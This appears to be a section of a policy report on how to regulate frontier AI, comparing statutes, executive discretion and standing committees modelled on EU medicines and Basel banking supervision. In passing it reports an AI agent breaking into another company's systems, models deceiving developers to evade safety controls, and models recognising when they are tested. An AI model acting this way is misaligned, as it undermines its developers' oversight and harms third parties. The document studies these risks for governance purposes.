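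Another case concerned strontium ranelate, an osteoporosis medicine that increased the risk of heart attacks. PRAC recommended suspending it in January 2014. The following month the CHMP decided to keep it available for patients with severe osteoporosis who had no heart disease and could not take anything else. The CHMP accepted PRAC's view of the risk but thought doctors could control it by screening patients. The same prediction about doctors' behaviour later proved wrong for starch.

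PRAC's advice has influence partly because rejecting it requires an explanation. The CHMP has to give scientific reasons for departing from PRAC, and the Commission has to explain in detail any decision that departs from the agency's opinion. A court can examine both explanations. The American agencies that dropped their 2023 proposal did not have to explain their decision to the Basel Committee. A legislature that doesn't want to give an AI committee binding power could still require the responsible minister to answer the committee's recommendations by a fixed date and publish the reasons for any refusal.

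### What the EU may delegate

The EU keeps the final decision with the Commission partly because of a court ruling about scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner for coal and steel, let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that shared the cost of imported scrap among steelmakers. An Italian company, Meroni, challenged a bill under the scheme, and in 1958 the Court of Justice ruled in its favour.

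Under the *Meroni doctrine*, an EU institution may delegate only powers it has itself, and it must define them clearly enough for a court to check how the other body uses them. It may not delegate wide discretion to make policy, because the public could then no longer hold the institution accountable for the policy.

The Court has since applied the doctrine less strictly. In 2014 it upheld the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. Britain had argued that this power gave the agency too much discretion. The Court answered that the legislation specified when the agency could act, what it had to consider and whom it had to consult, and that any ban was temporary.

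An independent European committee could therefore probably update a test for biological-weapons assistance if the legislation specified what the test had to measure and which evidence the committee had to weigh. Giving it the power to decide how much catastrophic risk the public should accept would be much harder to defend. The doctrine thus requires legislators to be most precise at the start, when they know least about the technology.

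Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, its staff can exercise the Commission's discretion. But the commissioners can overrule the staff, and a company that fails to persuade the Office can take its case to them.

### An agency's reading of its own statute

American law has changed on how far courts defer to an agency's reading of its statute and on whether Congress can protect the agency's leaders from being fired by the president. Both changes matter for an AI safety body.

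The first change came in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring fishermen challenged a rule making them pay for observers on their boats. Since *Chevron* (1984), courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice, so judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

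Suppose Congress requires developers to conduct "adequate testing", and an agency decides that this means giving the model 50 attempts per question. A developer that wants to give it only one attempt can argue for its own reading in court, and the judge no longer has to defer to the agency's. If the statute instead requires "the tests that the agency prescribes", the court should ask only whether the agency stayed within its power and gave good reasons. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can delegate discretion this way.

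The ruling is therefore less damaging to standing bodies than it may look, provided that legislators grant the power expressly. But express wording won't cover every case. If a statute regulates "models" and companies start selling systems that combine a dozen small ones, a judge may decide whether the law still applies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court also required clear authorisation from Congress for powers of great economic importance, which might well include the power to halt a model worth billions of dollars.

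### Commissioners the president can dismiss

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. President Trump had dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without the cause the statute required. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that supported the independence of many American commissions.

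According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court's reasoning in *Slaughter* probably extends to any commission that issues binding regulations, decides cases or sues companies on the government's behalf. On the same day, the Court upheld the removal protections of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

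In the United States, the ruling largely prevents Congress from using political independence to make a regulator's promises believable, the approach Buol and Vaughan had suggested. Congress can still create an AI commission with long terms and expert members, but a president who wants a particular model released could probably dismiss any member who objects. The main federal bills would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department anyway, so the ruling doesn't disrupt their design.

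The Congressional Research Service lists some substitutes, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or more than a simple majority. Suppose a five-member AI commission needed four votes to weaken a test. A president whose party held three seats would need at least one vote from outside the party. But if the law counted only the members still in office, the president could dismiss the other two and let the remaining three decide. To prevent this, the law would have to require four votes even when seats were vacant.

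If every decision required four votes, the commission could not weaken the test while two seats were empty, but it also could not replace an obsolete one. Congress would therefore do better to require four votes only for decisions that reduce protection.

Advisers may be no safer from dismissal. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to have a committee of outside scientists but does not protect individual members. The Biden administration dismissed every member in 2021, and the Trump administration did the same in 2025.

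### Government by request

In the United States, officials currently decide case by case whether a company may release a frontier model. This approach, *executive discretion*, uses neither a fixed rule nor a deliberative body.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was supposed to set up something milder. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The section on these models disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

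Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

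Two weeks after the order, the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5's customers had to wait until the government lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the model (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

OpenAI's case was less clear-cut. In late June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman called this "not our preferred long term model". After more tests by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official replied that "No such permission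 is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

ARI calls the two episodes together "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The record fully supports this for Anthropic, which received a legal order. For OpenAI it is a reasonable inference, because the company had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market. People with quite different politics have drawn the same inference. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes President Trump, did so in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Dean Ball, who helped write the president's AI policy, did so in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, and added that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it.

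The voluntary scheme did not supply an answer. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the scheme's contents or who had seen it. The White House still had not published the scheme by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Even a developer that wants to comply may not know in advance whether its model is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the classified criteria will not go through public comment.

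This arrangement's main advantage over both alternatives is speed. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day, while PRAC took 11 days at its fastest. Officials may also have had secret evidence that they could not safely share. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

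The order also removed any doubt that the government would stop a valuable model, which Kydland and Prescott would have expected it to avoid. But a threat changes what companies do only if they know how to escape it. A developer that cares only about its own costs will buy a safeguard if

> (chance of a halt without it − chance of a halt with it) × cost of a halt > price of the safeguard

If the safeguards cost $3 billion, the invented price used earlier, and a halt costs the developer $10 billion, the safeguards are worth buying only if they reduce the chance of a halt by more than 30 percentage points. Under a clear rule, they might reduce it from 90 per cent to 5, which is worth $8.5 billion to the developer. If nobody knows the criteria, they might reduce it only from 50 per cent to 40, which is worth $1 billion. In that case the developer skips the safeguards, even though the government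 halts models quite often.

An AI company may gain more from good relations with officials. OpenAI briefed the government before its launch and kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Such meetings can improve safety if the officials ask good questions, but they can also benefit companies that the president likes. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a defence contract, so outsiders had reason to question its motives and no published criteria for checking them.

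The courts also offer companies little protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. Anthropic says the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act would partly provide such a process.

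Executive orders are also the easiest of these measures to abolish. President Biden's order on AI, which required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, took effect in October 2023. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

### Statutes that governments postpone or ignore

A statute can go unenforced after it passes. In April 2024 the US Congress gave the Chinese owner of TikTok until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business, or app stores would have to drop it. The law named the company and passed with large majorities from both parties, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. The day after the deadline, President Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days. He repeatedly extended the pause until a sale went through in January 2026. A president could also suspend enforcement of a fixed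 AI safety duty if he or she thought that enforcing it would help China.

Legislatures can also postpone a law before it takes effect. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk uses of AI that was due to start in February 2026, then delayed it to June 2026.

The European Union did the same on a larger scale. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, were due to start in August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to comply, but the European standards organisations responsible for writing them fell behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, or by final deadlines if they were not. The Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates. They delayed the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

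The missing standards were a real problem, because the legislators had written the duties into statute but left essential detail to other bodies. When those bodies were late, the duties were delayed too. Critics saw the delay as a retreat under pressure from industry and the United States, and companies had certainly lobbied for it.

The postponement left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, and they became enforceable on schedule. Their Code of Practice had come out two months late. So far, then, the Act's rules for frontier developers have lasted better than its rules for high-risk uses.

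The EU at least had to publish a proposal, debate it and hold votes to move its dates, while the White House needed only a letter to withdraw Fable 5 from the market. The TikTok case shows that such procedures protect a rule only if the government feels bound by the law, but even there everyone could see which deadline the president was ignoring.

A statute can give a standing body similar protection. The EU's pharmaceutical reform will abolish three of EMA's committees, and it took 43 months to go from the Commission's proposal to the Parliament's final vote. A statutory AI commission in the US would be equally hard to abolish, but after *Slaughter* a president could probably replace all its members quickly, provided the Senate approved the new ones.

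## How far the banking and medicines evidence applies to frontier AI

PRAC could learn from hospital records, and the Basel Committee could learn from bank collapses. A committee for frontier AI would have fewer records to study and, ideally, no comparable failures, so it might not be able to learn in either way. It would also have to judge products that can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and the handful of companies that make these products know far more about them than any regulator does.

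### Counting harm that hasn't happened

According to EMA, EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025 and now holds more than 31 million. About 85 per cent of the signals that PRAC assessed that year drew on its data.

Nobody could collect anything similar on AI catastrophes, and a clean record says surprisingly little. Suppose every release of a frontier model carries the same chance *p* of a catastrophe, and *n* releases pass without one. By the usual convention, a statistician can rule out only the values of *p* that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely:

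> (1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, or roughly p > 3/n

PRAC could detect the AstraZeneca vaccine's very rare clots only because tens of millions of people had received it. Frontier AI developers release far fewer models. Five developers that each release four models a year would release 40 in two years. If none of the 40 caused a catastrophe, the chance of one per release could still be about 7 per cent. To show that the chance was below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, which would take 150 years.

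An AI committee would therefore have to learn mostly from near misses, but the first reporting laws are not designed to collect many of them. According to the National Law Review, SB 53's "critical safety incidents" include loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A California State Assembly analysis sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems and hurt nobody, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the developer might not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

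The public has learned almost nothing so far from the first reports under these laws. California will not start publishing anonymised, aggregated information about incidents until 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). In the best-known case under EU law, OpenAI did not file a report about its agents' incident in May.

Developers are also the first to interpret their own incidents, whereas doctors and patients can report a drug's side effects without asking the manufacturer what caused them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list that includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed its models' hacking incidents on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. The distinction matters because a company can quickly fix a badly configured test, whereas misaligned goals might be a reason to stop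 using the model.

AI developers can search records of how customers used a model on their servers, whereas nobody records what happens each time a patient takes a tablet. A regulator with access to those records could study attempted misuse in detail, but it would learn little about a danger that had never appeared.

Scarce data weakens the best argument from PRAC's record, that a standing body learns from results. It doesn't help the case for a detailed statute, because legislators would have even less evidence when they wrote it. Scarce data is a reason to put a broad duty to report near misses into statute and let a standing body widen the definition of an incident.

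### What an outside reviewer could establish

Accountants agree on how to calculate a bank's capital ratio, even if they dispute the inputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has no equivalent measure and states its conclusions in words. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in the company's models "very unlikely", and says that if such misalignment existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm.

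Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of such misalignment at 1 per cent and the chance that safeguards would then fail at 30 per cent, while another puts them at 10 and 45. Ignoring the possibility that a misaligned model never tries anything, their estimates of catastrophe are

> 1% × 30% = 0.3% and 10% × 45% = 4.5%

The two reviewers might describe their views in similar words, but one thinks the danger is 15 times as great as the other does. Researchers could settle such a disagreement about German banks' loans by counting the defaults, but they have no comparable record of outcomes for AI.

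METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a skilled outside reviewer can establish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, each more capable model needs a new assessment.

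Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. This was still useful, because it included examples missing from the public version that led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

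Outsiders can also find plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but said the report's evidence for it was inadequate. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of later evidence, including the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

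Anthropic has since given METR more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that from 15 October six METR staff had company computers, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

But access did not settle the hardest questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had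 been low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

That finding is a problem for proposals that a statute should order a halt at a fixed threshold. Experts with unusual access could say only that the models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company had written for itself. If a statute used the same threshold, whoever judged whether the models had crossed it would in effect decide whether to halt.

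Tests also become less useful as models improve. In June METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too well to be told apart. It also highlights Anthropic's admission that for 11 months it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. Reviewers who rely on a company's own account can easily overlook the same problems.

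Unlike medicines in clinical trials, AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that this may happen more often than it believes. The problem is worst for published tests with fixed passing scores, which is currently a strong reason to prefer a body that can change its tests and weigh several kinds of evidence.

A standing AI committee would be harder to oversee than bank supervisors are. If bank supervisors accept risk estimates that are too low, loans eventually default and researchers can show the error. If an AI committee went easy on a developer, it might be impossible to prove, so the committee would need to publish its reasoning in more detail than the Basel Committee does.

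### Who knows enough to regulate

Knowledge about medicines is widely held. The doctors who linked semaglutide to sudden sight loss used their own patients' records and didn't need the manufacturer's permission. Outsiders can also test a released AI model, but to test an unreleased one, they need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

The public bodies that would have to match the developers' knowledge started small. The Commission gave the AI Office €46.5 million from existing budgets when it created the Office in 2024, and a year later the Office had a little over 125 staff, including lawyers, policy officers and administrators. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to regulate, had the largest budget of the three, about £66 million a year, and more than 100 technical staff. These figures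 predate August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The EMA, by comparison, has about 900 staff and can call on several thousand experts in national agencies.

Public-sector pay makes it difficult to catch up. In 2025 the British institute advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, and an American civil servant on the general federal pay scale could earn at most $195,200. The AI Office hires on the Commission's ordinary pay scales. Anthropic, by contrast, was offering researchers more than $300,000 before shares. ARI suggests housing federal examiners somewhere with special hiring and pay powers, such as a national laboratory. ARI expects examinations to become too numerous for the government before they become too difficult, which is optimistic at these salaries.

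Private evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, but regulators are still working out who qualifies. In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence, and in October the Office still described its views as open to change.

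METR would have trouble passing a strict version of that test. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

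Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with banking fails on that point. Gyges's verdict on independence seems too harsh, since METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. But an evaluator that depends on an invitation can only inform the public, and someone else needs the power to act on what it finds.

Scarce expertise is a reason to delegate rather than write detailed statutes, because legislators know even less than CAISI or the AI Office. But the scarcity also makes regulatory capture more likely. The Basel Committee adopted banks' internal models partly because the banks understood them best, and an AI committee without strong technical staff would depend on developers in the same way.

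### Decisions that nobody can reverse

PRAC usually acts after patients have started taking a medicine, because a government can still change the warnings or withdraw the product. A hosted AI model, which customers reach through the developer's servers, is at least as easy to withdraw. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no order can bring the copies back. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Developers often publish the weights of capable models. Of the eight models that Bommasani and colleagues named as examples of the frontier in March 2025, three had downloadable weights: Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3.

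A hypothetical example shows why the two kinds of release need different treatment. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has a hidden ability that would cause $100 billion of harm if the model stayed available. Three more months of testing would reveal the ability but delay $1 billion of benefits. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it after 5 per cent of the harm has occurred.

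| | Expected harm if released now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 2% × $5 billion = $0.1 billion | $1 billion | Release and monitor |
| Published weights | 2% × $100 billion = $2 billion | $1 billion | Test first |

PRAC's record is therefore a reasonable guide to supervising hosted models, provided that the regulator hears about problems quickly. It is of little use for published weights, where only the decision before release matters, so the case for a fixed duty is stronger there. A statute could forbid a developer to publish the weights of a covered model until it had completed the current tests, and let a standing body set those tests. The body could then correct a bad test at its next review, but it couldn't waive the requirement to test.

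Internal use complicates this division. The July incidents happened during testing, before any customer was involved. A regulator that examined models only at release would have been too late, whether or not the models were hosted.

### Few companies and rival governments

Banking rules have to be general because thousands of banks must follow them. There are perhaps five frontier developers, so a regulator could know each one well. ARI wants a permanent oversight team modelled on the one the Federal Reserve uses for the largest American banks. The small number of developers is the most encouraging difference for supporters of standing bodies, because PRAC handles individual cases quickly.

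The small number of AI developers also has drawbacks. Stigler would expect five rich companies to organise more easily than five thousand. Researchers would struggle to detect capture statistically. They found the errors in banks' internal risk models by comparing many banks' estimates for the same borrowers, but when one AI developer out of five reports unusually low risk, its models may really be safer. A committee could create such a comparison by having several evaluators examine the same AI model separately.

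Competition between countries weakens both statutes and committees. A developer can sell access to a model from almost anywhere, so governments will probably be tempted to wait for each other, as they did with Basel's rules on trading losses. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and either country is large enough to delay the others.

In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei makes a related argument about companies, saying a responsible one can raise the whole industry's standards far more effectively if it is at the frontier. A government could say the same of its country and conclude that it must not slow its own developers. This pressure is a reason to make duties hard to loosen, which favours a statutory floor. A standing body is still useful for negotiating with foreign regulators, within the limits Basel III ran into.

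### Which safeguards have a record

Proposals for an AI committee come with safeguards against these weaknesses. Most of them have had little or no test in either field.

| Safeguard | Failure it is meant to prevent | Basel Committee | PRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor that only rises | Duties weaken a little at each review | No such floor; members have gone below agreed minimums | No such floor |
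| Fixed cycles plus event triggers | Reviews come late or never | Regular meetings, but major changes mostly followed crises | Works well |
| Separate approval and monitoring | Officials defend their own approvals | Does not approve products | In use; effect unmeasured |
| Public or patient members | Experts overlook harm or share the industry's outlook | None | In use; suggestive evidence |
| Published dissent | Members hide pressure or weak reasons | Negotiations are secret | Possible; effect unmeasured |
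| Government-assigned evaluators | Evaluators go easy on clients | Not used; banks' own estimates were too low | PRAC appoints its own assessors |
| Sunset clause | An outdated regime survives | None | None |

Combining fixed cycles with triggers has the best evidence. PRAC meets every month whether or not anything has gone wrong, and much of its agenda depends on new information. At its October 2026 meeting, it opened a review of Deanxit, a medicine for depression and anxiety, and began examining a safety signal for immunoglobulin medicines, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026). When the AstraZeneca reports arrived, PRAC didn't wait for its next regular meeting.

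The release of a new AI model is an obvious trigger for a review, but a poor substitute for regular reviews. After assessing risks at several companies, METR (2026) concluded that periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising for misalignment than assessments of single models at release. In California's version of this, large developers must send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a developer may choose another "reasonable schedule", so the company being monitored partly controls how often it reports.

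The floor that only rises addresses a failure that is easy to find among AI companies. Nathan Calvin, the critic whose list Mowshowitz reproduces, complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends both that framework and the company's looser safety policy as necessary for flexibility. A statutory floor would deliberately remove some of that flexibility. The closest evidence from banking is discouraging, because the EU kept capital requirements below the Basel minimum for some loans and faced little more than a poor compliance rating. An AI floor would therefore need a regulator or a court that could enforce it.

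Separating approval from monitoring let PRAC disagree with its sister committee over strontium ranelate, but not overrule it. The American testing order combines two other roles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers' money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Officials would still make the final decision, and the extra step would take time.

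Patient members hold too few votes on PRAC to decide much, so their influence is more likely to come from what they know. After families spoke at the valproate hearing in 2017, PRAC recommended much stricter rules, but it also had new French data, and nobody can say which mattered more. An AI committee would have trouble finding the equivalent of patients, because the victims of a future catastrophe are not yet an identifiable group. People who run hospitals, power grids and public health services might be the closest equivalent, because they would have to cope with an attack.

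If the Basel Committee had published dissents, it would have been much easier to study, because its members' positions became public only through a leak. Publishing them might also have made lobbying easier, since a bank could have checked whether its national regulator had kept a promise. For AI, a sensible compromise would be to publish minority opinions with their reasons but without names. METR already has the right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted important evidence, a smaller form of openness that at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

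The strongest evidence for assigning evaluators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, not from banking or medicines. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it supports ARI's proposed package of assignment, pooled fees and checks more strongly than it supports assignment alone. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging an AI model, and a false reading is easier to prove.

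The Basel Committee and PRAC offer no evidence on sunset clauses, and the clauses' record in American legislatures is mixed. ARI tries to avoid habitual renewal by staggering reviews over the later years of its nine-year regime, and Congress's audit office would examine each function before the regime ended. The reviews would give legislators evidence, but they wouldn't protect the public if Congress were still undecided on the last day, when the federal testing duties and the emergency power would lapse together. A safer clause would end only the regulator's power to add new duties. Existing duties would stay in force until Congress voted to change them.
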